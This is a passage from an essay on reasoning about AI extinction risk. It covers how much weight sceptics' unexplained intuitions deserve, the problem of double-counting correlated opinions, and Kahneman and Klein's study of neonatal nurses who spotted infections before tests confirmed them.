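Under these assumptions, one person's feeling would lower the probability from 5% to about 2.5%. Agreement among all ten would lower it only to about 2.2%, so the other nine add little. Their agreement is some evidence that the claim is false, but also that the feeling comes from their shared background.

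Polling people from very different countries and professions would be more informative than asking friends and colleagues, if the people polled had formed their opinions independently.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

A feeling can reflect real knowledge even when the person can't explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and found a set of warning signs, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme.

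A doctor who had ignored these nurses until they could give reasons would have put babies at risk. It would be a similar mistake to ignore an experienced engineer's doubts about AI just because she can't yet defend them. But a blood test could soon confirm the nurses' hunches, and no comparable test exists for a hunch about extinction. People also can't tell whether a hunch comes from skill by how it feels.

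Pessimists can copy the researchers' method. They could ask a sceptic which past episodes AI catastrophe reminds him of, and what exactly seems similar. An investor might answer that he has heard hundreds of founders promise to change the world and later seen what became of their companies. That long practice with clear feedback may have made him good at noticing exaggeration. His feeling would then be a reason to doubt an AI company's claims about its next product, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible. An engineer might say that complicated systems usually break down long before they could take over anything. Other people can check that claim against actual AI systems. Once they have, the result should replace her feeling in the calculation, because including both would be double counting again.

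Experts also get the feeling that something doesn't fit. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a sign of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, are good at sensing that a patient's symptoms match no illness they know. They then stop relying on intuition and search carefully for the diagnosis, rather than concluding that the patient is well.
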